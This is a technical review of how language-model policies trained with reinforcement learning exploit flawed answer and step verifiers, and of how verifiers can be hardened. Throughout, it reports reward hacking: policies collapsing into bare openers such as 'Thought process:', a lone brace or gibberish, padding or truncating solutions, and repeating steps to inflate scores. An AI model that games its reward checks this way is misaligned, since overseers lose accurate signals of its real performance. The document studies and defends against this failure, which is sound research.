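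To investigate why the mathematics verifier worked on code, Chen and colleagues compared the patterns in selected and unselected responses. For each response s, they calculated how strongly every weight θᵢ in a reference model F influences its output:

Aᵢ = |θᵢ · ∂F(θ, s)/∂θᵢ|

Two responses count as similar if they depend on the same weights to a similar degree. Responses to mathematics and programming problems had a similarity of 26.75 before selection. This rose to 30.95 after each verifier selected responses in its own subject, and to 29.07 or 29.42 when responses were selected in only one subject.

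Chen and colleagues conclude that step verifiers give higher scores to responses with similar underlying patterns. They illustrate this with a correct response that reconsiders its reasoning and receives a higher score. If verifiers do score familiar patterns higher, they could work well on a new subject whose solutions follow those patterns and fail on a familiar subject whose solutions do not.

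The similarity figures are weak evidence for this preference because a perfect verifier might produce the same increase. Selection also makes correct responses more common, and correct responses in the two subjects may resemble each other more than incorrect ones do. Chen and colleagues also did not measure familiarity directly, since they compared selected responses with one another and not with the verifiers' training data. A test restricted to correct responses, measuring how closely each resembles the training solutions, would show whether the verifier gives higher scores to familiar patterns.

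## What models learn when trained against a flawed verifier

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded text more common, so a response that exploits a verifier's occasional mistake can become the policy's usual output. Suppose a policy solves 40% of its training problems. An accurate verifier gives it an average reward of 0.40. A flawed verifier might accept the opener "Thought process:" with nothing after it on 67% of problems, as Qwen2.5-72B did on one of Zhao and colleagues' question sets. The policy would then earn an average of 0.67 by sending only that opener, without solving any problems.

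Sending the opener earns more reward on average than attempting the problems whenever the checker accepts the opener more often than the policy solves the problems. A policy that solved 80% of the problems would lose reward by sending the opener every time, but could still gain by sending it only on the problems it usually fails. The incentive is therefore strongest for weak policies and hard problems.

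Many training set-ups subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from the model it started as. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both models give every response the same probability. If a policy always writes one response that the starting model wrote with probability p, the divergence is −log p, or 9.2 for a response that the starting model wrote once in 10,000 attempts. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the divergence by 0.01, so switching to the opener would reduce the reward by about 0.09, leaving 0.58. The multiplier would have to exceed about 0.03 for genuine answers to receive a higher net reward. Zhao and colleagues also rescaled the rewards during training, which changes the exact threshold.

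### A run that collapsed into openers

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem in a run of this kind, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier. They trained the policy on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a dataset collected from the web. Partway through, the policy's responses fell below 30 tokens while its divergence from the starting model surged. Neither happened in a comparison run that did not collapse.

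After training, the policy answered 94.26% of 5,000 other questions with "Thought Process:" and 3.00% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Most of the remaining responses were variants such as "To solve this problem, I'll follow these steps:". The checker still judged about 90% of the responses correct.

Training could reinforce bare openers even if the starting model rarely wrote them. The run sampled about 120,000 responses, four per question. If the starting model stopped after an opener once in 10,000 attempts, the run would include about 12 such responses without any increase from training, and the checker would reward most of them.

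The policy may not have settled on the phrase that the checker accepted most often. On the question set behind the 67% figure, the same checker accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." slightly more often (70.5%). Once one phrase dominates, the policy rarely samples the alternatives, so training has little chance of finding one that gets a higher reward. However, the collapsed run used different questions, and "Thought Process:" may have worked better on them.

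A developer who watched only the reward would have thought this run was a success. The obvious warning was the drop in response length, but that sign is not reliable, because other policies have exploited checkers with long text.

### Which checkers held up in training

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared several checkers as sources of reward. They also started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained it with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They set the divergence penalty to zero.

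Most of the checkers were hybrids in which a rule-based program judged each answer first, and a language model rechecked only the answers the program rejected. This recovers correct answers in unusual forms, but it offers no protection against content-free responses. When the program rejects a lone bracket, for example, the bracket goes to the language model, which can still accept it.

The table shows accuracy in percent after training on three datasets. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint, and the third is for the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Before training, the policy scored 41.0 on the mathematics benchmarks and 36.4 on GPQA-Diamond.

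| Source of the reward | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then an untuned 1.5B reasoning model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the same 1.5B model fine-tuned as a checker | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned checker on all three datasets. To detect this, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. On DeepScaleR, the fine-tuned checker's rewards surged after about 450 training steps, while GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The policy had learned to write either a single character, such as "{", or long gibberish. The checker's rewards and GPT-4o's grades diverged after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. The mathematics columns use the best checkpoint,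 so they understate the damage in runs that later collapsed.

The lone brace is also the response that fooled Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Lyu and colleagues' retest.

#### Why ordinary accuracy did not predict the failure

Fine-tuning had made the checker better at its ordinary task. On answers that the rules did not accept, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But its roughly 20,000 training examples all came from a reasoning model's attempts at problems, so they contained little guidance on how to judge text with no answer.

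Tests with deceptive responses did not predict well which checker the policies would exploit either. Fine-tuning made the checker accept empty symbols more often (29.5%, up from 23.6%) but gibberish less often (10.6%, down from 20.8%). General-Verifier accepted gibberish 18.1% of the time. Gibberish therefore fooled the original checker and General-Verifier, which the policies never exploited, more often than it fooled the fine-tuned checker, which they did exploit.

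Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the untuned model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the policies in all runs started from the same model, and the one trained against the fine-tuned checker did exploit it. A checker may nearly always accept one particular string even if its average acceptance rate over many strings is much lower, and the policy may produce only some of those strings during sampling. The prompts also differed. The untuned model's prompt contained only the two answers and an instruction to reject nonsense such as random strings, while the fine-tuned model's prompt also included the question. Zhao and colleagues found that including the question makes some checkers accept more empty responses. Fine-tuning is therefore a plausible cause of the failure, but the comparison does not isolate its effect.

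xVerify-3B-Ia, which returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning, had the best record of the checkers. In the deceptive-response tests, it accepted gibberish and empty symbols on at most 0.2% of problems. During training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades, and the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 problems reached 21.7%, compared with 15.3% for rules alone. Huang and colleagues argue that deceptive text has less to influence when a checker writes no reasoning. However, they report this run only up to step 550, about 100 steps after the fine-tuned checker began to fail on the same dataset, so xVerify-3B-Ia might have failed later.

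None of the runs showed exploitation of the rule-based verifier, but it withheld reward from many correct solutions. It recognised only 47% of correct answers on WebInstruct-Verified, and the policy trained on its verdicts finished 3.6 points behind the one trained with General-Verifier. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to verify.

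### Training on step scores alone

Step verifiers can reward a policy without reference answers, but the reward then doesn't check the final answer. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way on 2024 AIME problems, once with each of two verifiers.

With Skywork-1.5B, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems. Tiwari and colleagues describe the resulting solutions as elaborate but flawed.

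With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Much of this second result comes from how the step scores were combined into a reward. The Qwen verifier's reward was the lowest step score, so an extra step can lower the reward but never raise it. The safest response is therefore a single sentence with no errors. Similarly, in Xie and colleagues' subtraction example, the opening line alone outscored the full solution.

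Low accuracy on its own is weak evidence that these verifiers prevented learning, because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy had little accuracy to gain on AIME problems. Suppose the policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts and the algorithm samples eight responses at a time. Then 92% of groups contain no correct response. Even a perfect checker of final answers would give every response in such a group the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from that group under GRPO. Tiwari and colleagues do not report a control run rewarded for correct answers, which would show how much improvement was possible. The verifiers still clearly failed, because they gave rising scores to solutions that were nearly all wrong.

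Easier problems can produce a different result. In Agrawal and colleagues' PRISM experiments, a policy of the same size kept solving GSM8K problems when rewarded by the original Qwen verifier. The choice of verifier also matters. Tiwari and colleagues searched directly for text that inflates scores and had far more success with Skywork-1.5B than with the larger verifiers.

### How much of the gain came from style

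Tiwari and colleagues then estimated how much of the Skywork policy's higher score depended on how its solutions were worded. They took its solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which were not in its training data, and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. If the higher score had come from better reasoning, the reworded solutions should have scored just as well.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
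|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the average by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style.

Accuracy on the training problems remained near zero, so the other 57% of the gain, labelled the content component, did not come from better reasoning either. Rewording leaves many superficial features in place, including the number of steps, the amount of notation and the general shape of an argument. A verifier could reward any of these, in which case 43% would understate the share of the gain that came from form.

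The figure could also be too high, because rewording may lower scores for reasons unrelated to what the policy learned. The new phrasing may be less like the verifier's training data, or the rewriter may make an unclear passage harder to follow. Tiwari and colleagues do not report scores for reworded solutions from the untrained policy, which would measure this effect. If rewording lowered those scores by 0.03, for example, 0.139 of the drop would be specific to training, and the share would fall from 43% to 35%.

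Rewording alone probably has little effect on scores, since it barely changed those of the larger Skywork verifier in PRM-BiasBench. The drop of 0.169 is much larger, which supports the claim that training had adapted the policy's wording to the verifier. But the smaller verifier may be more sensitive to rewording in general, and flawed AIME solutions may be harder to reword cleanly. The 43% is best read as a rough estimate for one policy and one verifier.

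### Policies that write less

Rewarding the correct final answer does not remove the problem if step scores still count toward the total reward. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* introduced URSA, a system for mathematics problems with images. The researchers trained their 8-billion-parameter policy in three separate runs. The first rewarded only a correct answer, the second added the average step score to that reward, and the third kept the answer reward and also gave each step its own score.

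On a test set of 500 problems, both runs that used step scores ended with lower accuracy than the run that used only final answers. Their responses also became shorter and contained fewer steps as training continued. The policy had learned to score well with the verifier in ways that did not help it reach the answer.

The URSA researchers trace this to the verifier's training labels. Once a solution has gone wrong, later steps are unlikely to lead to the right answer, so they get negative labels. In about 302,000 examples, the researchers had a language model insert a misreading of the image and then label every following step negative. The data also included about 553,000 incorrect solutions from the policy and only about 180,000 correct ones. Late steps therefore had negative labels more often than early ones, and a verifier could learn to treat a late position as a sign of error.

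A policy can raise its average step score by stopping sooner. Suppose the first three steps of a solution score 0.90 each and the next three score 0.70. The full solution averages 0.80, but stopping after three steps gives an average of 0.90. If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, the shorter version has a higher expected reward unless stopping early lowers the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points or more.

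This explanation fits the results, but the URSA researchers did not test it by relabelling the data and retraining the verifier. Longer solutions also have more chances to contain real mistakes, so even an accurate verifier might give their later steps lower scores.

#### Using the verifier only to question correct answers

Their remedy, called PS-GRPO, gives step scores a smaller role. An incorrect answer always earns 0. A correct answer earns 1 unless the verifier's score falls sharply from one step to the next, in which case it earns less:

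fall = (score of step − score of next step) / score of step

If the score falls by 30% or more from one step to the next, the reward drops from 1 to 0.5. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 triggers the penalty because it is a third of the earlier score, but a gradual decline from 0.90 to 0.80 to 0.70 does not. A late step can therefore score somewhat lower without reducing the solution's reward. A response that consists only of an opener earns nothing because it contains no correct answer.

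PS-GRPO halves the reward for a correct answer when the verifier's score falls sharply during the solution. The researchers chose this rule because the verifier remained useful for comparing solutions during training, even though its raw scores had become a poor target. PS-GRPO improved average performance on six benchmarks by 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for training on final answers alone. Average accuracy was lower when a sharp fall cancelled the whole reward (56.3%) than when it cancelled half (58.2%).

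The rule still leaves some incentive to write less, because a correct solution written as a single step has no next step to compare and so cannot incur the penalty. The rule also requires reference answers, which step verifiers would ideally make unnecessary.

### Policies that repeat themselves

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite behaviour in text-only mathematics. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the scores of ordinary step verifiers made its responses very long and repetitive. A measure of repeated word sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1, came close to its maximum. Rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell.

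The two findings are compatible if the step scores were combined differently. If the reward is the average step score, an extra step lowers it whenever that step scores below the average of the others. Summing positive scores means that every extra step raises the reward. Ten steps at 0.90 add up to 9, and repeating them brings the total to 18. A summed reward would explain the repetition, although differences between the verifiers could also have contributed. The policy's preference for long or short text depends on how the step scores are combined as well as on any preference the verifier has learned.

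#### Conditional reward modelling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues propose a verifier whose step scores combine into the probability that the whole solution is correct. For each step t, it estimates h(t), the chance that this step is the first to go wrong if all the earlier ones are sound. The chance that a solution with T steps never goes wrong is

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

and the reward for each step is

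r(t) = log(1 − h(t))

The rewards add up to the logarithm of S(T). If three steps have a 5%, 10% and 2% chance of being the first error, the solution has an 83.8% chance of being sound. The three rewards are −0.051, −0.105 and −0.020. Before rounding, they add up to −0.177, which is the logarithm of 0.838.

The verifier learns to make the product S(T) high for solutions with the right final answer and low for those with a wrong one. When the answer is wrong, it also learns to locate the first error. Because every reward is zero or negative, repeating a step can never increase the total reward.

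The table shows accuracy in percent after reinforcement learning. PURE is an earlier method that values a partial solution by the lowest score among the remaining steps. The last column averages the published results on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step verifier | 71.6 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
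| PURE | 76.0 | 36.7 | 26.6 | 42.2 |
| Conditional verifier | 77.8 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| Correct final answers only | 76.2 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 43.7 |
| Conditional verifier and correct answers | 80.4 | 42.1 | 33.3 | 49.7 |

Training against the conditional verifier worked much better than training against the ordinary one and produced no comparable growth in repetition. It even beat training on correct answers alone, but much of that lead comes from AIME 2024, where the scores were 13 of 30 problems (43.3%) and 9 of 30 (30.0%). On MATH500, the lead is only eight problems out of 500. Adding a reward for correct answers lowered the AIME result to 10 problems but improved the other five results, which suggests that test sets as small as AIME are noisy.

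Zhang, Shan and colleagues also report that the policy became more reflective. They measured this by counting expressions such as "rethink" and "let's check" per 1,000 tokens, which does not distinguish real checking from a habit of writing these phrases. Accuracy on MATH500 rose over the same period, which makes real checking plausible, but the correlation does not show that checking caused the improvement.

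The formula prevents a policy from gaining by repetition, but it does not by itself prevent the policy from collapsing into writing only an opening sentence. An opening sentence with a 1% chance of being the first error scores −0.010 on its own, which is higher than the −0.177 for the complete solution above. S(T) is the chance of a correct answer only when step T completes the solution.

The policy kept solving problems in these runs. It may have avoided the collapse because a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics rarely stops after its first sentence, which would give reinforcement learning few such responses to reward. Starting from a policy that sometimes writes only an opening sentence would test whether the conditional verifier resists this failure or the policy never encountered it.

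## Training verifiers on augmented data

Whereas PS-GRPO limits the damage a flawed verifier can do during reinforcement learning, data augmentation is meant to repair the verifier beforehand. It adds constructed examples to the verifier's training set so that a superficial cue no longer predicts the label. Unlike CoLD's corrections and Causal Reward Adjustment, which add to the scoring formula or procedure, data augmentation leaves the scoring method unchanged.

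### Two ways to break a correlation

One way to augment the training data is to add responses that contain the cue but no substantive reasoning, such as an opening phrase with no solution after it, and label them incorrect. The other is to add pairs of responses that differ only in the cue and train the verifier to score both versions alike.

In the invented training set from earlier, 850 of the 1,000 steps are correct, and a model that can detect only one phrase scores steps with the phrase 0.93 (595/640) and steps without it 0.71. Adding 200 incorrect steps that contain the phrase lowers the first score to 0.71 (595/840), so the phrase no longer affects the score. Adding 400 instead lowers it to 0.57, so the phrase counts against a step. The right number to add depends on how strongly the phrase was associated with correctness in the original data, which a developer rarely knows.

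Adding paired examples balances the data automatically. Suppose the developer copies each of the 1,000 steps with its label, then removes the phrase from the copies that have it and adds it to those that don't. The enlarged set has 1,000 steps with the phrase and 1,000 without it, and 850 in each group are correct. Both scores therefore become 0.85, whatever the original correlation was. However, the developer has to know the cue and be able to change it without affecting the step's validity. Negatives have a separate use, because a verifier can learn from them about kinds of text missing from its original training set.

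### Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues used negatives to train Master-RM, an answer checker designed to reject content-free responses. They started with the 160,000 examples behind Multi-sub RM, whose responses came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The procedure had five steps:

1. Sample 20,000 of the examples at random.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, solve each question step by step, with every sentence on a new line.
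3. Keep only the first sentence of each solution.
4. Label all 20,000 sentences NO.
5. Add them to the original data and fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples, in a single pass.

For a question about a school class's charity donations, the sentence kept was "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average" of the amounts. It mentions the right quantities but calculates none of them. Zhao and colleagues checked that none of their ten test responses appeared among the new examples.

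The table shows the effects of the original data and the augmentation separately. The first two columns give false positive rates for the ten content-free responses, and the last two give accuracy on ordinary responses. All figures are percentages.

| Checker | Average false positives | Worst case | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 12.6 | 31.0 | 89.05 | 80.2 |
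| Multi-sub RM (160,000 original examples) | 1.1 | 11.5 | 95.0 | 82.5 |
| Master-RM-7B (180,000 examples) | 0.1 | 2.9 | 94.45 | 84.4 |
| Master-RM-32B (180,000 examples) | 0.8 | 5.4 | 95.15 | 86.8 |

The average fell from 12.6% to 0.1%, and about 92% of that fall came before any augmentation. Multi-sub RM's own prompt may explain some of this earlier drop. The rest of the fall comes from a cleaner comparison, because Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B share a starting model and a prompt.

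The augmentation mainly reduced errors on NaturalReasoning. Multi-sub RM already accepted almost none of these cues on the other four question sets, but on NaturalReasoning it accepted a blank space on 11.5% of questions, a colon on 11.0% and "Thought process:" on 10.9%. Master-RM-7B reduced these rates to 0.1%, 2.9% and 2.0%. For a developer using the verifier as a reward, these worst cases matter more than the one-point fall in the average.

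The added negatives were sentences, so the improvement on blank spaces shows that the training generalised. The remaining errors suggest that it generalised less well to text unlike those sentences. The test response most like the training negatives was "Let's solve this problem step by step." On NaturalReasoning, both versions of Master-RM accepted it at a rate that rounded to zero, but the 32B version still accepted a comma on 5.1% of questions and the Spanish word for "solution" on 5.4%. Zhao and colleagues did not train a 32B checker on the original data alone, so the contribution of augmentation at that size is unknown.

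For mathematics, leaving the question out of the prompt achieves some of the same protection without training.

#### The effect on ordinary accuracy

Adding 20,000 examples labelled NO could make a verifier reject too often. After augmentation, accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points on VerifyBench and rose by 1.9 points on VerifyBench-Hard. The rounding of the published figures is consistent with test sets of 2,000 and 1,000 responses. If so, the verifier made 11 more errors on VerifyBench and 19 fewer on VerifyBench-Hard, and both changes could be chance. Agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa on 500 responses, was 0.91 before augmentation and 0.90 after.

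These results are good evidence against a large loss of accuracy but weak evidence for an improvement, especially since there was no control run with 20,000 extra ordinary examples.

### Paraphrase consistency

The *reWordBench* researchers used the second construction. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase every response in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated conversations, and trained a reward model to give the original and the paraphrase similar scores. Their loss for each response is

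(R(original) − s)² + α(R(original) − R(paraphrase))²

Here R is the model's score, s is the human rating, and α, which they set to 10, controls how strongly the two scores must agree. As a comparison, they also tried plain augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another example with the same rating:

(R(original) − s)² + (R(paraphrase) − s)²

The two losses penalise errors differently. Suppose the rating is 3. If the model gives both the original and the paraphrase a 4, the plain augmentation loss is 2 and the consistency loss is 1. If it gives the original a 4 and the paraphrase a 2, the plain augmentation loss is still 2, but the consistency loss rises to 41. Plain augmentation penalises only distance from the rating, while the consistency loss is much lower when both versions share the same error.

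The test used pairs of responses from RewardBench, altered in 28 ways, including misspellings, irrelevant text and layout changes. The table shows how often each model ranked the better response higher in the reasoning pairs, which cover code and arithmetic.

| Training | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Drop, all alterations | Drop, paraphrases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 4.9 |
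| Plain augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 | 4.9 |
| Consistency loss | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 | 5.5 |

Consistency training reduced the drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs by 4.9 points. Accuracy on altered pairs rose by 3.2 points, and the other 1.7 points came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. Unexpectedly, the drop for paraphrases, which the model had trained on, did not shrink, while the drop for the other alterations fell from 21.9 to 16.6 points. HelpSteer2 has no dedicated code or arithmetic section, so the model may have learned to ignore surface form in general without learning which rewordings of a calculation are harmless.

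In all of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the better response puts the final answer in a box and the worse one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. A high RewardBench score for reasoning can therefore partly reflect a formatting cue, which makes the results of the next two methods harder to interpret.

### Responses paired with the wrong questions

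Paraphrasing requires a language model to rewrite each response. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead pairs existing responses with different questions. The responses keep their length, layout and stock phrases but no longer answer the question they are paired with.

Their data consisted of about 700,000 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response to the same question. For each pair, they drew two other pairs at random, treated those responses as answers to other questions, and labelled the new combinations by two rules:

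- A response to the question beats a response to another question, even if it was the rejected one in its original pair.
- Two responses to other questions tie.

If 80% of preferred responses are longer than their rivals, a model can reach 80% accuracy on the original data by counting words. The ties penalize this strategy, because a longer response to the wrong question should not score higher than a shorter one. They also penalize reliance on any other feature that a response keeps when it is paired with a new question, so the method does not need a list of cues.

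To test this, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred responses in the training data, then trained one reward model with the augmentation and one without it. In best-of-N selection, the augmented model chose responses with this opener less often, though the results appear only in a chart. The test resembles the problem of stock openers in reasoning verifiers, but its prompts were general requests.

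Accuracy over all of RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on its reasoning pairs fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, which increased errors on those pairs by nearly three quarters. Liu and colleagues suggest that superficial cues affect mathematics and code less, which would explain why accuracy on reasoning did not improve, but not why it fell.

A more likely cause is that the new pairs train the model to favor relevance. They rank a wrong solution to the right question above a correct solution to another question, and a model can learn this by comparing topics. After examples that the original model already handled well were filtered out, the training set had 2.4 million examples, and only about 29% were original pairs. A much smaller share of the training therefore covered the distinction that matters most for a verifier, between a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.

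### Edits to one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines ties of this kind with examples of real differences in quality. Its method, Crome, first uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify the qualities that should determine a response's score for each question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Gemini then rewrites responses to change one quality at a time, improving weak responses and damaging strong ones. The reward model learns to prefer the better version of each.

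For the ties, Crome moves a pair of responses to an unrelated question. With Δ for the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss on tied pairs is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign that would reward unequal scores, but the intention is clear from the text.) The ties include the rewritten pairs. If making an answer more accurate also made it longer, the same two texts appear again as a tie under a question where neither is accurate, so the longer one should not score higher there.

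The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. Srivastava and colleagues trained all the models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and retrained RRM for comparison. A pairwise model reads both responses together, while a separate-score model rates each one alone.

| Starting model and design | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
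| Gemma-2-9B, separate scores | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 88.7% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate scores | 79.4% | 82.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 46.7% | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, separate scores | 79.3% | 73.4% | 83.5% |

Crome did best in all six comparisons. It beat standard training by an average of 6.0 points, excluding the small pairwise model, whose standard version performed no better than guessing.

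RRM improved reasoning in five of the six rows, although it reduced reasoning in the paper that introduced it. The training data may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' original pairs included about 162,000 from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, and their standard model already scored 94.6%. Diluting such data with pairs that are easy to tell apart by topic could harm reasoning, while a model trained on general conversations has less reasoning ability to lose.

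The quality of Crome's edits also affects the result. When Gemma-3-27B did the rewriting instead of Gemini, accuracy for the first row's design was 91.1%, and the gain over standard training was 6.3 points rather than 8.5. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the method's strength comes more from its causal design than from the rewriting model's knowledge. The figures only partly support this, since about a quarter of the gain disappeared with the weaker model.

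Some of these gains may come from RewardBench's formatting flaw rather than better judgement of the mathematics, but two other tests are reassuring. Crome's pairwise Gemma-2-9B model beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of altered input from reWordBench. In best-of-N selection on GSM8K, Crome consistently led to more correct answers than either alternative, though these results appear only in a chart.

Srivastava and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the method need not name each superficial cue. In a simplified model with k relevant qualities, ℓ superficial features and m edited examples, one term in the error of the learned scores grows as

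√(log(k + ℓ) / m)

With five relevant qualities, increasing the number of superficial features from 100 to 10,000 raises this term by only 41%. The proof assumes that changing a relevant quality never changes a superficial feature. They acknowledge that real edits to relevant qualities do change superficial features, which is one reason they need the ties.

### Examples built from a checker's mistakes

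In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) augmented the training data for an answer checker with examples based on how existing checkers fail. They collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. Experts reviewed 5,000 labelled examples and wrote down the reasons for wrong verdicts, which fell into more than 20 groups. The researchers then used templates based on these groups to construct new training examples. These examples target faults such as being too lenient towards conceptual errors in fluent responses and rejecting correct answers for trivial formatting errors.

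Two further additions resemble the paired construction. In the first, DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to three equivalent forms of a reference answer, and an algebra program confirmed that they were equal. This was meant to make the checker treat answers such as 1/√2 and √2/2 alike. The second varied the wording of the checker's instructions. This addresses a weakness, because Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" at very different rates in two studies that both left out the question.

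CompassVerifier can also return a third verdict, "invalid", for responses that are cut off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer. Ordinary two-label training data has no separate category for these responses, which make up about 7% of VerifierBench, the test set built alongside the verifier.

Liu and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance across several subjects, including mathematics. The test responses do not overlap with the training data, but they come from the same collection and show many of the same kinds of error. Success on this test is therefore weaker evidence of performance on faults that the experts never saw.

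The selection of examples may also preserve some faults. Three Qwen2.5 models first judged each response, and the researchers discarded any on which all three agreed because they considered it too easy. An empty response that all three wrongly accepted would be discarded too.

### Untested cues and new shortcuts

A verifier trained to reject known cues may still accept others. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to their English openers and found several that also fooled GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50.0% of GSM8K questions and "Solution:" on 36.6%. They tested these phrases only on GPT-4o, so Master-RM's rates for them are unknown. The original ten responses also don't include the lone brace that fooled a newer checker in Lyu and colleagues' retest. Zhao and colleagues note that cues might also occur later in a solution, in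 phrases of reflection or self-checking, but leave these to future work.

Augmentation can also create a new shortcut. All 20,000 of Master-RM's new negatives are a single sentence, so the verifier could learn that short responses are wrong. If 16,000 of the original responses were equally short and half of those were correct, adding the negatives would cut the share of correct responses among short ones from 50% to 22%. The true figure may be less extreme, because Multi-sub RM's prompt describes the response as the final step only, which suggests that many of the originals were short.

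Authorship could become a cue in the same way. GPT-4o-mini wrote all of the new negatives and none of the original responses, so its typical phrasing predicts NO perfectly in this training set. The VerifyBench results make a severe problem unlikely, but they do not isolate short correct answers or solutions by GPT-4o-mini.

Zhao and colleagues could have remedied this by also training on the full solutions they had truncated, labelled by whether each reached the reference answer. The same first sentence would then appear in both correct and incorrect examples, and only the text after it would determine the label. Crome's training data already has some of this balance, because Gemini writes both improved responses, which are preferred, and degraded ones, which are rejected.

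A correction can easily overshoot, as apparently happened with several of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. In RRM's data, for example, the preferred response was the longer one in about 60% of pairs before augmentation. Afterwards, preferred responses were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

### Whether constructed examples keep their labels

The paired construction fails if the edit changes the answer. A paraphrase that drops a minus sign turns a correct solution into a wrong one, but the consistency loss still penalizes any difference between their scores. With α at 10, a model that correctly gave the original 1 and the broken paraphrase 0 would incur a penalty of 10, so training would push the two scores together despite the error. reWordBench reports that its paraphrases looked reasonable in small manual checks, but it does not guarantee equivalence. Its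 training data was mostly conversation, where a small change of wording is less likely to reverse the verdict than in a derivation.

Srivastava and colleagues compared several kinds of tie and got the best RewardBench results by moving responses to an unrelated question. Paraphrasing did worse, which they attribute partly to paraphrases that accidentally change the content. Moving a response leaves its text unchanged, and the response is almost certain to be wrong for a random question. But on reWordBench's altered inputs, the best results came from a different kind of tie, in which a language model rewrites the rejected response to match the preferred one's content. Avoiding edits therefore makes the labels safer but doesn't always make the model more robust.

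Truncation can produce false labels, because the first sentence of a solution to an easy question may already state the answer, and Master-RM's procedure would still label it NO. Zhao and colleagues describe these first sentences as typically free of any solution, but do not report how many they checked. If 2% contained a correct answer, the training set would have 400 short, correct responses labeled NO.

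CompassVerifier's algebra check is the most reliable of these safeguards for final answers in mathematics, but it cannot confirm that a reworded argument is still valid, as training a step verifier would require. All the methods in this section train answer checkers or reward models that judge whole responses. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions might transfer most easily to step verifiers, since Tiwari and colleagues' table suggests that step verifiers often accept a solution paired with an unrelated question.

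### Policies trained against augmented verifiers

Training a policy against a checker probes for weaknesses much more persistently than a fixed test does, but there is less evidence about how these checkers hold up in training. Zhao and colleagues do not report training a policy with Master-RM as its checker. A policy would gain little from the ten responses they tested. Even the most successful one, on the question set where it does best, earns a reward on only 2.9% of questions from the 7B version and 5.4% from the 32B version, so sending it every time would increase the reward only for a policy that solves fewer than that. But a policy could find a response outside the ten that earns rewards more often. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker accepted gibberish less often than the untuned version did, yet it was the one their policies exploited.

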